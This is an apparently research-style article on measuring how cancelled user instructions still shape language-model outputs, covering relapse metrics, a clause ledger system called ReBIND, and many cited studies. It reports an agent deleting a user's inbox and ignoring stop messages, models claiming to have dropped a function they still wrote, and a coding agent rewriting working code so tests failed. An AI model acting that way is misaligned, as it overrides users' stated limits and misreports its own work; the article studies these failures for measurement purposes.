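# Measuring how much each earlier instruction still influences a language model's response before it is delivered

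## What it means for an earlier instruction to still influence a response

People who work with a language model over many turns add, change and cancel instructions as they go. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to define an extra, empty helper function named `audit_log` in every solution. The assistant does so for a few tasks, the user cancels the requirement, and several turns later `audit_log` still appears in the code. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) uses this case as an illustration, and its logs contain real outputs of the same kind. In one, the model wrote a cancelled function, `helper_check`, with a comment inside it that the function had been removed. In another, the model defined the cancelled function `verify_bounds`, then wrote at the end of its reply that it had not.

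Those logs come from scripted tests, which differ from the story in two ways. The scripts included only the user's messages, so the prompt contained no earlier solutions for the model to copy. The cancelling message also went beyond lifting the requirement by telling the model to stop defining the function.

The practical problem is to measure how strongly each earlier instruction still shapes the next response before that response reaches the user. Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of the user's instructions and pairs each with a small program that tests for it. It estimates each instruction's effect by comparing responses sampled with and without that instruction, and it can rewrite the conversation as a fresh specification that omits the cancelled parts. Zhu tested ReBIND on 67 short Python tasks with Chinese-language scripts, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small model by the standards of late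 2026, with two stronger models as controls.

### Why a cancelled instruction can go on acting

A language model receives a chat as one text. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, software joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers that show who is speaking, and the model continues that sequence. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but the model still reads the same text, and OpenAI bills the earlier turns as input each time.

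The request for `audit_log` and the message cancelling it both remain in the prompt, so to respond correctly, the model must follow the later message instead of the earlier one. Old text left in the prompt interferes with this. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue in which a user first prefers to learn visually, then switches to reading, and later remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, the model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". A simpler test in the paper reassigned one variable repeatedly. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 gave an earlier value of that variable. The model made almost no errors on prompts of equal length without the reassignments, so length alone does not explain the errors.

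Earlier text can influence a response even if it was never an instruction. In a purchase problem from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user wants four bags, suggests two, and then rejects that idea, so the right answer is still $300. Across eight models, conversations with a rejected proposal like this scored on average about 8 percentage points lower than the same conversations without one. However, harmless clarifying questions in the same place lowered scores by 4.4 points, so more than half of the loss may come from extra talk of any kind.

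The model does not always receive the whole conversation again. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, many applications replace the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary can omit an instruction entirely. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest what to delete from her inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the agent lost the instruction at that point. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

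Chance also affects the response. A model writes one token at a time and usually draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce `audit_log` on one run and not on the next. Responses can vary even when the settings are fixed. Zhu sent an identical request twice with the same random seed and got back 1,032 tokens, then 1,023. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, made their models always choose the most likely token and still saw results move by a few points between runs. Whether an instruction still influences the response is therefore a question about how often responses to the same prompt would show the behaviour. A single output containing `audit_log` proves that the behaviour can happen, but its absence from one output proves very little.

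Most developers who build on a commercial model have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal activations. Guo and colleagues worked with open models, so they could examine the internal state. In dialogues where Qwen answered with an outdated value, a simple classifier reading that state still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, so the update was still present but unused. A lost update and an unused one look the same in the output. Developers with black-box access can only change the input and observe how the outputs shift.

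### Clauses in force and clauses withdrawn

We measure influence for each clause, which is a single instruction that can be checked separately. A whole message is too coarse a unit because it can contain several instructions. For example, "keep it short and use bullet points" contains two, which the user may later cancel separately. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same unit for coding agents, defined as the smallest behaviour that a user can switch on or revoke and that a test can check independently. It also records where each behaviour applies and whether it is required or forbidden.

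A clause is in force if the user has stated it and has not withdrawn or replaced it. The net state is the set of clauses in force at a given turn. Wu and colleagues compute it by replaying the conversation. With N for the net state, W for the clauses the user withdraws at turn t and G for those the user gives at that turn, the rule is

N_t = (N_{t−1} \ W_t) ∪ G_t

that is, take the previous set, strike out what the user withdraws, and add what the user gives. An amendment does both at once.

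In an example from Varshney and Yadav, a user asks for a bulleted summary, then limits it to a hundred words, and later cancels the bullets. The user asks about another subject before returning to the summary. At that point, the net state holds one formatting clause, the word limit. The bullet-point clause has become a tombstone, which records the text of a withdrawn clause that the model no longer has to follow. When a clause is amended, its old version also becomes a tombstone. If the user asks for bullets again, the bullet-point clause comes back into force.

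Persistence is the fraction of clauses in force that a response satisfies. If two clauses are in force and the response satisfies one, persistence is 0.5. A relapse is a response that does what a withdrawn clause required when no clause in force requires it. If the user cancels the empty `audit_log` and later requests a working logger with the same name, a solution that defines `audit_log` is not a relapse, because the new request requires it.

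Wu and colleagues insist that withdrawing an instruction does not prohibit what it asked for. If a user says only "you no longer need to add `audit_log`", a solution that includes the function breaks no clause in force. It still counts as a relapse, because nothing in the net state accounts for the function being there. In Zhu's scripts, the cancelling message also forbade the function, so the same output is disobedience. The relapse rate on those scripts may not carry over to cancellations that only withdraw the instruction.

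These terms distinguish two failures. In the first, which is better known, a clause still in force has stopped acting. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, found that models follow their instructions less accurately as the conversation lengthens. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, the persistence of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Yue's inbox is another example, although there the clause seems to have dropped out of the prompt rather than stopped acting while still in it. The second failure is relapse, in which a withdrawn clause is still acting. A single response can show both failures, as a bulleted summary of 150 words would at the end of the conversation above.

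The evidence is against treating the two as opposite ends of one scale that runs from forgetful models to stubborn ones. When Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow single instructions better, both its persistence and its relapse rate rose. A test that scored only the clauses in force would have recorded an improvement.

Wu and colleagues propose that two conversations that end with the same requirements in force should lead to the same tested behaviour, however the user arrived at them. By that standard, a cancelled clause no longer has any influence if the program is as correct as it would have been had the user never mentioned the clause. They gave coding agents the same final requirements in five ways: stated once, repeated, split over several turns, reached by replacing an older rule, and reached by cancelling a temporary one. Average success hardly differed (78.8% for the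 direct statement, 78.7% for the others). Yet of 100 cases in which the agent succeeded on the direct statement, 35 failed on at least one of the equivalent versions. Some of those failures must be chance, since each case had four more runs that could fail, and two of the four versions withdrew nothing. But the result shows that the average can stay steady while the tasks that succeed change.

### Matching an instruction, depending on it, mentioning it

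Three relations between a response and an instruction are easy to run together:

- The response matches the instruction: the user banned the word "very", and the reply does not contain it.
- The response matches because of the instruction: the solution defines an empty `audit_log`, which it would not have done unasked.
- The response mentions the instruction: the reply remarks that `audit_log` is gone, and the code indeed lacks it.

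A response that matches an earlier instruction is only weak evidence that the instruction influenced it. Varshney and Yadav measured the chance-satisfaction rate of each of their checks, which is how often an unconstrained model passes it. For a forbidden word, the rate was about 95%. If the user lifts such a ban and the next reply happens to avoid the word, nobody can tell from that reply whether the ban still had an influence. They therefore counted relapses only for kinds of clause that responses satisfy by chance at most 10% of the time. They also left out amendments where the new version implies the old one. For example, if a limit is tightened from 100 words to 80, a summary that correctly obeys the new limit necessarily obeys the old one too.

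A response depends on an earlier instruction if it would have been different without that instruction. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give the example of a user who suggests the answer X to a question. The model's agreement is independent support for the user only if the model would have answered X anyway, but the reply can look the same either way. Their test removes the suggestion and asks the question four more times. When the original answer was X, the suggestion counts as influential if X comes back at most once and as not influential if it comes back three or four times. They don't score cases where it comes back twice. Zhu applies the same idea to clauses, defining adherence as how often responses match a clause and incremental effect as how much that rate falls when neutral text replaces the clause.

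This definition of influence is narrower than the everyday one, as both papers acknowledge. A suggestion counts as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, or if it pushes the model to a third answer that is neither its original one nor the one suggested. The measurement can also miss a clause's influence. For example, a cancelled demand for terse code might leave later solutions a little short on explanation, but not short enough to pass the check for terseness.

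A response can name a withdrawn instruction without acting on it, and Zhu's detector accepts such cases as legitimate references, but the user may still not want them. In *AFVE-Bench*, Chu (2026) had models revise documents to replace an old organising idea with a new one. One login guide, for instance, had to drop persistent sessions in favour of a check on every request. Of 2,388 responses that fully adopted the new idea, 472 still exposed the old one, mostly by contrast, as in "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach". Chu counts these mentions as errors because the users in these tests had asked for a finished document, not an account of the edit. The new idea governs the text, so these responses are not relapses, but the abandoned request clearly still influenced what they say.

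In the opposite case, which is more likely to mislead readers, a response says it has dropped the instruction but still carries it out. A person who labelled 182 of Zhu's outputs without seeing the detector's verdicts disagreed with the detector on four. In each, the person had missed a function definition accompanied by a comment saying it had been removed. Even a correct statement about an instruction is poor evidence of what the response does with it. Varshney and Yadav trained a model to write out the net state before answering. On their in-distribution test, it listed the clauses in force and the tombstones exactly right on 92% of turns, but it enacted withdrawn clauses more than twice as often as the untrained model.

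### Before generation, on a draft, after delivery

Influence can be assessed at three moments. The first is before the model generates the response, when only the prompt is available and the developer can estimate how likely a behaviour is. To do this, the developer generates trial responses that nobody will receive, some from the full prompt and some from a copy with one clause neutralised, and counts how often the behaviour appears in each set. The developer can still change the prompt at this stage, but generating the trial responses takes extra computation.

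Once a draft is finished, the application can check whether it contains a relapse instead of estimating how likely one is. For code that parses, a checker can do this with almost no computation, and the application can hold back a draft that fails and request another. The checker must also cover the tombstones, because one that tests only the clauses in force will pass a correct solution with a stray `audit_log` in it. Applications that show the text to the user while the model is still writing can't check the finished draft first unless they give up the live display.

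The same check is still possible after delivery, but by then the response may already have affected the user. An unwanted empty function wastes a few seconds of the user's time. With an agent, the response may be an action. Yue sent her agent several messages telling it to stop, and it carried on. Delivered responses are useful for testing whether the earlier estimates were right.

A delivered relapse also becomes part of the conversation, so the model's next prompt contains a new example of the behaviour the user tried to stop. This may make another relapse more likely. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of an outdated value closer to the question in otherwise identical dialogues, Qwen's share of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the reminder described the value as outdated. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either arrangement. Zhu's scripts contain no assistant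 turns, so they could not show whether leftover code makes later relapses more likely in the same way.

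## How often withdrawn instructions keep acting, and in which models

Published relapse rates range from zero to about 40% of responses, depending mostly on the model and on how many similar instructions surround the cancelled one. The relapse rate also affects how often a detector's warnings are correct. If a detector catches 90% of relapses and wrongly flags 10% of clean responses, six in seven of its warnings are correct when 40% of responses relapse, but only one in twelve is correct when 1% do.

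### A small model under load, and two stronger ones

Zhu drew the 67 tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with unit tests. Each script states the task and then adds two, five or eight requests, each for one more empty helper function with its own name. A later message cancels the second request by name and asks for lean code, and the model then writes a single solution. In the delayed scripts, unrelated messages stand between the added requests and the cancellation, such as a request to note the time complexity in the docstring. In the immediate scripts, the cancellation follows directly. Qwen3-8B wrote the cancelled function in this share of its solutions:

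| Cancellation | 2 added requests | 5 added requests | 8 added requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 1.1% | 23.8% | 40.3% |
| Immediate | 0.7% | 10.5% | 30.4% |

In the delayed scripts, going from two added requests to eight raised the relapse rate by 39 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 48). The rise was consistent across tasks, with 45 having more relapses at eight requests and only one having fewer. The cause is less clear. Every added request has the same form as the cancelled one, so at the highest load the model has to provide seven nearly identical functions and omit an eighth. Eight unrelated instructions might interfere much less, but Zhu's grid doesn't include such a mixture.

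Relapse was more common at every load when unrelated messages came before the cancellation, and it more than doubled with five added requests. Unrelated messages after the cancellation made no detectable difference. When the model had to write its solution directly after the cancelling message, 23.3% of solutions relapsed. Zhu also asked for solutions at several distances, up to eight turns later, and the rates at the shortest and longest distances differed by only 1.7 points, well within sampling error. The test therefore provides no evidence that a cancelled instruction wears off after a few turns. A clean conversation also doesn't seem to relapse just because it gets longer.

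Neither of the two stronger models relapsed in the test. Qwen3-max, from the same family, gave 600 responses, and kimi-k2.7-code, from another developer, gave 594. If the responses were independent, each model's true relapse rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence (3/n for n responses without a relapse). The real bound is somewhat looser because the responses all come from the same 67 tasks. Kimi's first run returned many empty replies, which cannot contain a relapse, so Zhu discarded it and repeated the test with a higher limit on output length.

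These zeros may be due as much to the test as to the models. Qwen3-8B was also close to zero with two added requests, and its rate began to rise somewhere between two and five. The stronger models may have a similar threshold beyond eight requests.

### Forgetting grows with the conversation, relapse does not

Varshney and Yadav measured both failures in the same conversations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, before training it themselves, through 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. Unlike in Zhu's test, the model replied at every turn, and its replies stayed in the conversation. The clauses concerned form, such as a word limit, a fixed closing phrase or text all in capitals.

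Persistence fell at every step, from 88.7% to 65.3%. Relapse averaged 10.9% and showed no trend, staying between 9% and 13% at every turn after a change. Only 27.5% of the conversations had neither a broken clause nor a relapse at any turn.

The measured relapse rate neither rose nor fell as the conversation continued after the cancelling message. It should have risen if relapse came from that message losing influence with age, and fallen if old instructions, including withdrawn ones, lost influence with age. The two effects could in principle have cancelled out, but Zhu's result makes this a poor explanation, because nearly a quarter of solutions relapsed when the cancellation was the last message in the prompt, with no later conversation to weaken its influence.

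The two failures also respond differently to reminders. On a second set of 300 conversations, Varshney and Yadav placed an exact list of the clauses in force before every user message. Persistence rose from 79.9% to 87.7%, but the reminders evidently did little to stop models from following withdrawn clauses. Relapse went from 13.0% to 14.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the decline in persistence may come from how models process long texts. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small open models two different prompts followed by identical text, then measured how much their internal states still differed. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference falls by about a third each time the text doubles in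 length. Xiang attributes this to dilution, since a fixed prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention as the text grows. Artificially raising the attention paid to the prompt stopped or reversed the decay. A mild increase also made models follow their instructions more often, although they began to echo the instruction in their answers.

Models of similar size can differ considerably. On the set of 300 conversations, Qwen2.5-7B relapsed at a rate of 23.0%, compared with 13.0% for Llama, and it also satisfied fewer of the clauses still in force. Wording and subject matter had some effect too, as Llama's rate was 16.8% with new phrasings and new tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhu's, because Varshney and Yadav count the share of all withdrawn clauses that a reply enacts, while Zhu counts the share of solutions that contain one particular cancelled function.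 A developer who wants a base rate for an application has to measure it in that application.

### Withdrawals that remove too much

The opposite error is also common, at least when users withdraw evidence instead of instructions. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. After the user withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because of its score.

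Ten open-weight models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, all chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they gave the right answer in only 46.7% of the cases where it should have stayed the same, compared with 93.1% of those where it should have changed. The models seem to have abandoned the conclusion because one reason for it was withdrawn. Letting them write a short chain of reasoning first raised accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same to 74.5%. Two benchmarks of logical inference showed the same imbalance, but a third, which required tracking events in a story, showed the reverse when models answered without reasoning.

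Instructions can overlap in the same way. Suppose a user asks for bullet points and also asks that every report follow a template that uses them. If the user cancels the first request, the bullets should stay. A model that drops them has not relapsed and would look better on a test that counted only relapses, which is another reason to report persistence too. This kind of damage was rare in Zhu's scripts, where Qwen3-8B, without any intervention, satisfied 98.3% of the clauses still in force. But those clauses were mostly easy, and each required a separate function, so cancelling one gave little reason to drop another.

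### Whether stronger systems are free of the problem

Forgetting persists in more capable models. *SEQUOR* tested ten open-weight models and one proprietary model on 50-turn conversations. When the user gave one clause at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. When the user added clauses one after another, up to three, it fell by 63%. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single clause but 40% when clauses accumulated. It is a light model from March 2026, so these figures do not describe the strongest current systems.

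When a user replaced an old clause with a new one, accuracy jumped back to its first-turn level, then declined faster than before. Models therefore readily adopt a new instruction, even late in a conversation. *SEQUOR* scores only the clauses in force, so these results don't show whether the replaced clause still influences the response.

More recent and much stronger agents still follow outdated instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied the files in which developers record a project's conventions for coding agents. These files often contain conventions the project has since dropped. For example, a team may move its code from `print` to a logging library but leave the line prescribing `print` in the file. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file and the existing code disagreed in this way, then asked Claude Code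 (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature.

The experiment had 320 runs, half of them with a remedy. In the 160 runs without it, the agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. Claude Code did so in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, and in one of those it listed the existing modules as violations of the file. Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

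The agents obeyed an old line that nobody had withdrawn, so this is not relapse as defined here. Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. The remedy fits this explanation. Adding one sentence to the user's own settings, to give existing code precedence when the two disagree, raised the share of choices in which the agents followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

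The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Zhu's clean results for stronger models. If anything, it suggests that capable agents respond well once someone tells them which source takes precedence. The danger is in changes the user doesn't state. A ledger that records only explicit cancellations would list the `print` rule as in force, and a measurement would correctly show that the rule has a strong effect, but the developer couldn't learn from either that the team no longer wants it.

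Models can also lose track of the current state after a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues gave two frontier models logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked for the current state of one item. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its misses were responses cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the history. These errors are not relapses either, because the logs record facts rather than instructions, but working out which instructions still apply after hundreds of edits is the same type of task.

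The study also found progress between models. After 256 changes to one value, GPT-4o returned an outdated value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. More capable models seem to handle more updates before they start to fail, but they still fail on the difficult logs. When a user plainly cancels a simple instruction in a short conversation, a developer using a strong model can reasonably start by assuming a relapse rate below 1%. These studies give no comparable figure for long sessions with many revisions.

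### What might keep a withdrawn instruction acting

Zhu's scripts contain no model replies, so the cause of the 40.3% must lie in the user's messages and how the model handles them. One possible cause is that a cancelling message such as "do not define `sanitize_args`" puts the unwanted name near the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. Varshney and Yadav found that Llama's relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 38.0% when their list of clauses in force also named the withdrawn ones, under a heading that told the model not to follow them.

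In Zhu's test, by contrast, relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7% after the addition of a one-sentence reminder that named the cancelled function and said the user had revoked it. The two tests used different models and different kinds of clause, and the other test repeated a whole list before every message, while Zhu's added a single sentence. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Naming a withdrawn instruction is evidently not harmful in itself, but it is not a safe remedy.

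Competition between similar passages is another possible cause, and it would fit the effect of load. In the models that Guo and colleagues examined internally, several old values of a variable could together attract more attention than the single current one. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of the errors, which indicates that attention helps cause them. However, their prompts contained many outdated values of one variable, while Zhu's contain one cancelled request among several valid ones. Nobody has traced that kind of relapse inside a model.

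Software around the model can also bring an old instruction back. Some agents store a user's preferences between sessions and look them up when they seem relevant. *TEPA* (2026) tested such a memory after users had completely reversed their preferences. Agents that added entries to memory but never removed any succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory. The outdated preference still matched the topic of the request, so the search was still likely to return it. The model may therefore follow its prompt perfectly and still act on a preference the user has withdrawn.

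In ordinary conversations, a withdrawn instruction may also keep affecting responses through the model's own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who first asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, another method, instead. The model's UMAP code was still in the conversation, and the model carried over a setting from it that caused a bug in the new program. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The user's original request was in the prompt both times, so the setting came from the reply.

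In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of earlier replies in conversations where the user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and scored the new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies hardly changed the effect, so the benefit did not come from a shorter prompt.

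Some effects are larger than that small average suggests. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time with a neutral one. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. This percentage overstates the benefit of editing, because trying several replacements gives several chances of a lucky improvement. In a control on one model, Qwen3-14B, edited replays still improved results more than unedited ones. Users in these conversations added information and did not withdraw instructions, so the experiment shows that single replies can carry errors forward, but not how often they carry forward a withdrawn instruction.

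Repetition may strengthen the influence of earlier replies. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction followed by between 1 and 50 scripted replies that contradicted it. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", but the scripted replies all say "EU". Averaged over all conversation lengths and all instructions of this fixed-answer type, Qwen3 235B followed the instruction least often (1% of the time), Llama 3.3 70B most often (99%), and Claude Opus 4.6 49% of the time. After three contrary replies, seven of the 13 models followed the instruction no more than half the time.

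General ability did not predict which models would follow the instruction on these fixed answers. The form of the output mattered more. When the task called for full and varied text, such as a translation or a persona, the average rate of following the instruction rose from 27% to 43% across models. Reasoning also helped. On such tasks, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 57% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it. An empty function that appears in identical form in every solution is more like the fixed answers than the varied text, so it may be one of the harder behaviors to stop.

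Camassa and Shiller's rates probably overstate the risk that a withdrawn instruction keeps acting, because their test puts the instruction first and the contrary examples after it. In a real withdrawal, the examples come first and the cancelling message comes last. Varshney and Yadav's conversations had this realistic order and included the model's own replies, and relapse did not increase as the replies accumulated. This is evidence against a strong tendency for relapses to build on each other, at least over eight turns, although a model that follows the cancellation also adds examples of the right behaviour with each reply. Running Zhu's scripts with and without the model's earlier solutions in the prompt would directly measure the effect of those solutions.

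## Splitting a conversation into instructions that can be checked

To estimate a clause's influence, a developer first needs an up-to-date list of the clauses and a way to decide whether a response satisfies each one. Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps both in a ledger. Each entry holds the clause's content, the wording the model sees, its position in the conversation, a checker (a program that tests whether a response satisfies the clause) and a history. The history contains the results of earlier measurements and the changes to the wording that the system has tried.

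Content and wording have separate fields because ReBIND sometimes rewords a clause to strengthen it. The rewording must leave the content and the checker unchanged. If the checker also changed, a clause might seem to gain influence only because its test had become easier.

### A ledger for six turns

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a weekly status update of at most 100 words, in bullet points. In the second message, the user wants every update to end with "Questions to Dana". In the third, the user raises the limit to 150 words, and in the fourth drops the bullets. The fifth message is about something else, how to decline a meeting. In the sixth, the user returns to the update, asks for the bullets again and wants a friendly tone. The ledger then looks like this:

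| Clause | Wording the model sees | Checker | History | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 100 words | "max 100 words" | Counts the words | Given at turn 1, replaced by clause 4 at turn 3 | Tombstone |
| 2. Bullet points | "in bullet points" | Looks for lines that start with a bullet | Given at turn 1, withdrawn at turn 4, restored at turn 6 | In force |
| 3. Closing phrase | "end every update with 'Questions to Dana'" | Compares the last words | Given at turn 2 | In force |
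| 4. At most 150 words | "you can go up to 150" | Counts the words | Given at turn 3 in place of clause 1 | In force |
| 5. Friendly tone | "keep it friendly" | Asks a second model | Given at turn 6 | In force |

The net state after turn 6 contains clauses 2 to 5. After turn 4 it contained only clauses 3 and 4, so the same bulleted update would be a relapse at turn 4 and correct at turn 6. A checker's result therefore means little without the net state at that turn. The fifth message doesn't change the ledger, but it shows why each entry should also record where its clause applies. Clause 3 applies only to updates, so advice about declining a meeting doesn't have to end with "Questions to Dana".

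Once somebody has listed the user's additions, changes and withdrawals, a short program can work out which instructions are in force. Identifying those edits in ordinary messages is harder, because "Never mind the formatting" could withdraw one instruction or three. In Zhu's tests and in those of Varshney and Yadav, scripts generated the edits, so the list was correct from the start.

Varshney and Yadav also asked Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current clauses itself before each answer. Its list matched the true one on 0.3% of turns. The model omitted rules, invented others from the text of the task and always left the list of withdrawn clauses empty. Its answers also got worse, with persistence falling from 79.3% to 58.7%. The trained version's lists were usually right for familiar types of clause, but only 51% were exactly right in a test that included new types. A much stronger model would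 presumably do better, but it still makes sense to have the model identify each edit and let a program apply it.

*SEQUOR* extracted clauses from real conversations in roughly this way. It gave an 80-billion-parameter model the user's messages and asked it to list the task and the constraints in each, with the constraints sorted into language, style, format and number. It left out constraints on content, partly because these were harder to extract. The prompt didn't ask the model to list withdrawals of earlier instructions, so *SEQUOR* doesn't show how well a model would recognise them.

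Mistakes at this step affect everything after it. If the ledger misses that the user cancelled a clause, the system will treat a return to that clause as obedience and may even strengthen it. One safeguard is to show users the ledger. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) sketches an interface in which a constraint enters the ledger only once the user confirms that an output satisfies it. Each entry shows its check and the turn at which the user confirmed it, and users can retire entries. The study did not test whether this helps. Waiting for confirmation would keep misreadings out, but it would also exclude any clause the model has never satisfied. Developers would particularly want to measure the influence of such clauses.

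### Choosing a checker

Every checker applies one interpretation of its clause. A checker for bullet points must either count numbered lists or exclude them. A simple text search for `audit_log` would match a comment saying that the function is gone. Zhu's checker instead parses the code and looks for a definition with that name.

A developer can test a checker before using it. Each of the 67 programming tasks came with three requirements: the solution must pass its unit tests, contain the expected function and use only Python's standard library. Zhu ran the 201 checkers for these requirements on a correct solution and on deliberately wrong ones, and every checker accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong ones. Two people also confirmed that every checker matched its requirement. Zhu notes that this confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the requirements and their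 checkers came from templates and both people could have missed the same flaw in a template.

Even a correct checker is of little use for detecting relapse if responses often pass it by chance. Of Varshney and Yadav's 18 clause types, only the forbidden word had a chance-satisfaction rate above their 10% limit, and all the others were below 5%.

The effect on a measured relapse rate is easy to estimate. If r is the share of responses in which the withdrawn clause is really acting and p₀ is the chance-satisfaction rate, the checker will pass a share of about

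r + (1 − r)p₀

Varshney and Yadav measured a 10.9% relapse rate for Llama. They kept only clauses with a p₀ below 5%, so chance should explain at most about five of those 10.9 percentage points. With a p₀ of 10%, chance alone could account for nearly all of them.

That estimate assumes the other clauses in force don't change the chance-satisfaction rate, which isn't always true. In the example above, the user raised the limit from 100 words to 150. A 90-word update satisfies both limits, but it may be short because of the new limit rather than the old one. Without any limit, the model might almost never write so little, so a rate measured on unconstrained answers would be too low. Varshney and Yadav exclude tightened limits but not relaxed ones. A fairer baseline removes only the clause in question and keeps the rest of the net state in the prompt.

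Zhu mostly avoided the problem by choosing a behaviour that models rarely show unasked. Although `validate_input` is a plausible name for a helper function, few solutions to a short exercise need an empty one. When Zhu left the cancelled request out of the prompt, none of the 378 solutions that parsed contained the function, which puts the chance-satisfaction rate below about 0.8%. Real users' requests are seldom so distinctive. *SEQUOR* kept a clause if each of its three judging models found that at least 70% of unconstrained responses failed to satisfy it. This allows chance-satisfaction rates of up to 30%, which is too high for counting relapses.

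### Deciding whether a match is a relapse

When the name of a withdrawn function appears in a response, ReBIND assigns the case to one of four classes:

- `true_relapse`: the response passes the withdrawn clause's checker, and no clause in force requires the behaviour.
- `near_compliant`: a clause in force independently requires the same behaviour, as when the user has since asked for a working logger called `audit_log`.
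- `high_overlap_replacement`: the response resembles the withdrawn behaviour because it follows a similar replacement clause. This could happen if the user replaced `audit_log` with `audit_log_v2`.
- `legit_reference`: the response mentions the withdrawn requirement without carrying it out, for example in a comment.

Only a `true_relapse` counts towards the relapse rate and blocks the response. The middle two classes prevent false alarms, but they also hide some real influence. When a clause in force requires `audit_log`, nobody can tell from the response whether the cancelled request also influenced it.

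The rule for scoring code that doesn't parse needs to be fixed in advance. Zhu counts such a response as failing the clause under test, so measured adherence can be too low but not too high. For a withdrawn clause, the same rule would be lenient, because a response counts as a relapse only if it passes the checker. Zhu therefore leaves unparseable responses out of the main relapse rates. This could distort a comparison between prompts that produce broken code at different rates. In one experiment, 0.2% of responses to the original conversation failed to parse, compared with 6.0% for a rewritten specification. Zhu repeated that comparison with every unparseable response to the specification counted as a relapse, and the specification still had the lower relapse rate.

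### Comparing the checkers with human readers

To test the checkers, the project lead and an outside programmer labelled 762 sampled solutions without seeing the checkers' verdicts. The study included the outside programmer so that the project lead would not be the only judge of whether the checkers worked. The two readers gave identical labels, and the checkers agreed with them on 95.4% of the solutions, including all 713 that parsed. The disagreements were all among the other 49, in which correct-looking code sat inside broken formatting. The checkers failed these under the rule for unparseable code, while the readers often accepted them.

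ReBIND combines many such verdicts into one diagnosis of how a clause is affecting the response. When Zhu replaced the checkers' verdicts with the human labels, 32 of 35 confident diagnoses stayed the same, so the formatting rule affects the final results only slightly.

A separate audit tested the relapse detector on 182 of 1,206 solutions. The sample consisted of all 82 that the detector had flagged, 60 that it had classed as mere mentions and 40 in which it had found no trace of the cancelled function. According to the first reader's labels, 95.1% of the detector's warnings were correct and it missed no relapses in the sample. The second reader agreed with the first on 91.8% of the solutions. In all 15 disagreements, at least one reader had chosen "cannot judge".

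Zhu treats the first reader's four disagreements with the detector as oversights, which would raise precision from 95.1% to 100%. But Zhu settled them by whether the code defined the function, and the checker uses the same rule, so the corrected figure is not independent evidence. Zhu treats the original figure as the main result. The sample also included few solutions without a trace of the function. This matters little here because a program can reliably tell whether a name appears in code, but it would matter for a less clear-cut clause.

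### Clauses that no program can decide

No simple program can tell whether an update sounds friendly. For clauses like this, developers can ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the response satisfies the clause. A judge makes many more clauses measurable, including real requests from *SEQUOR* such as "All responses must be snarky", but its verdicts are sometimes wrong and the extra model calls cost money.

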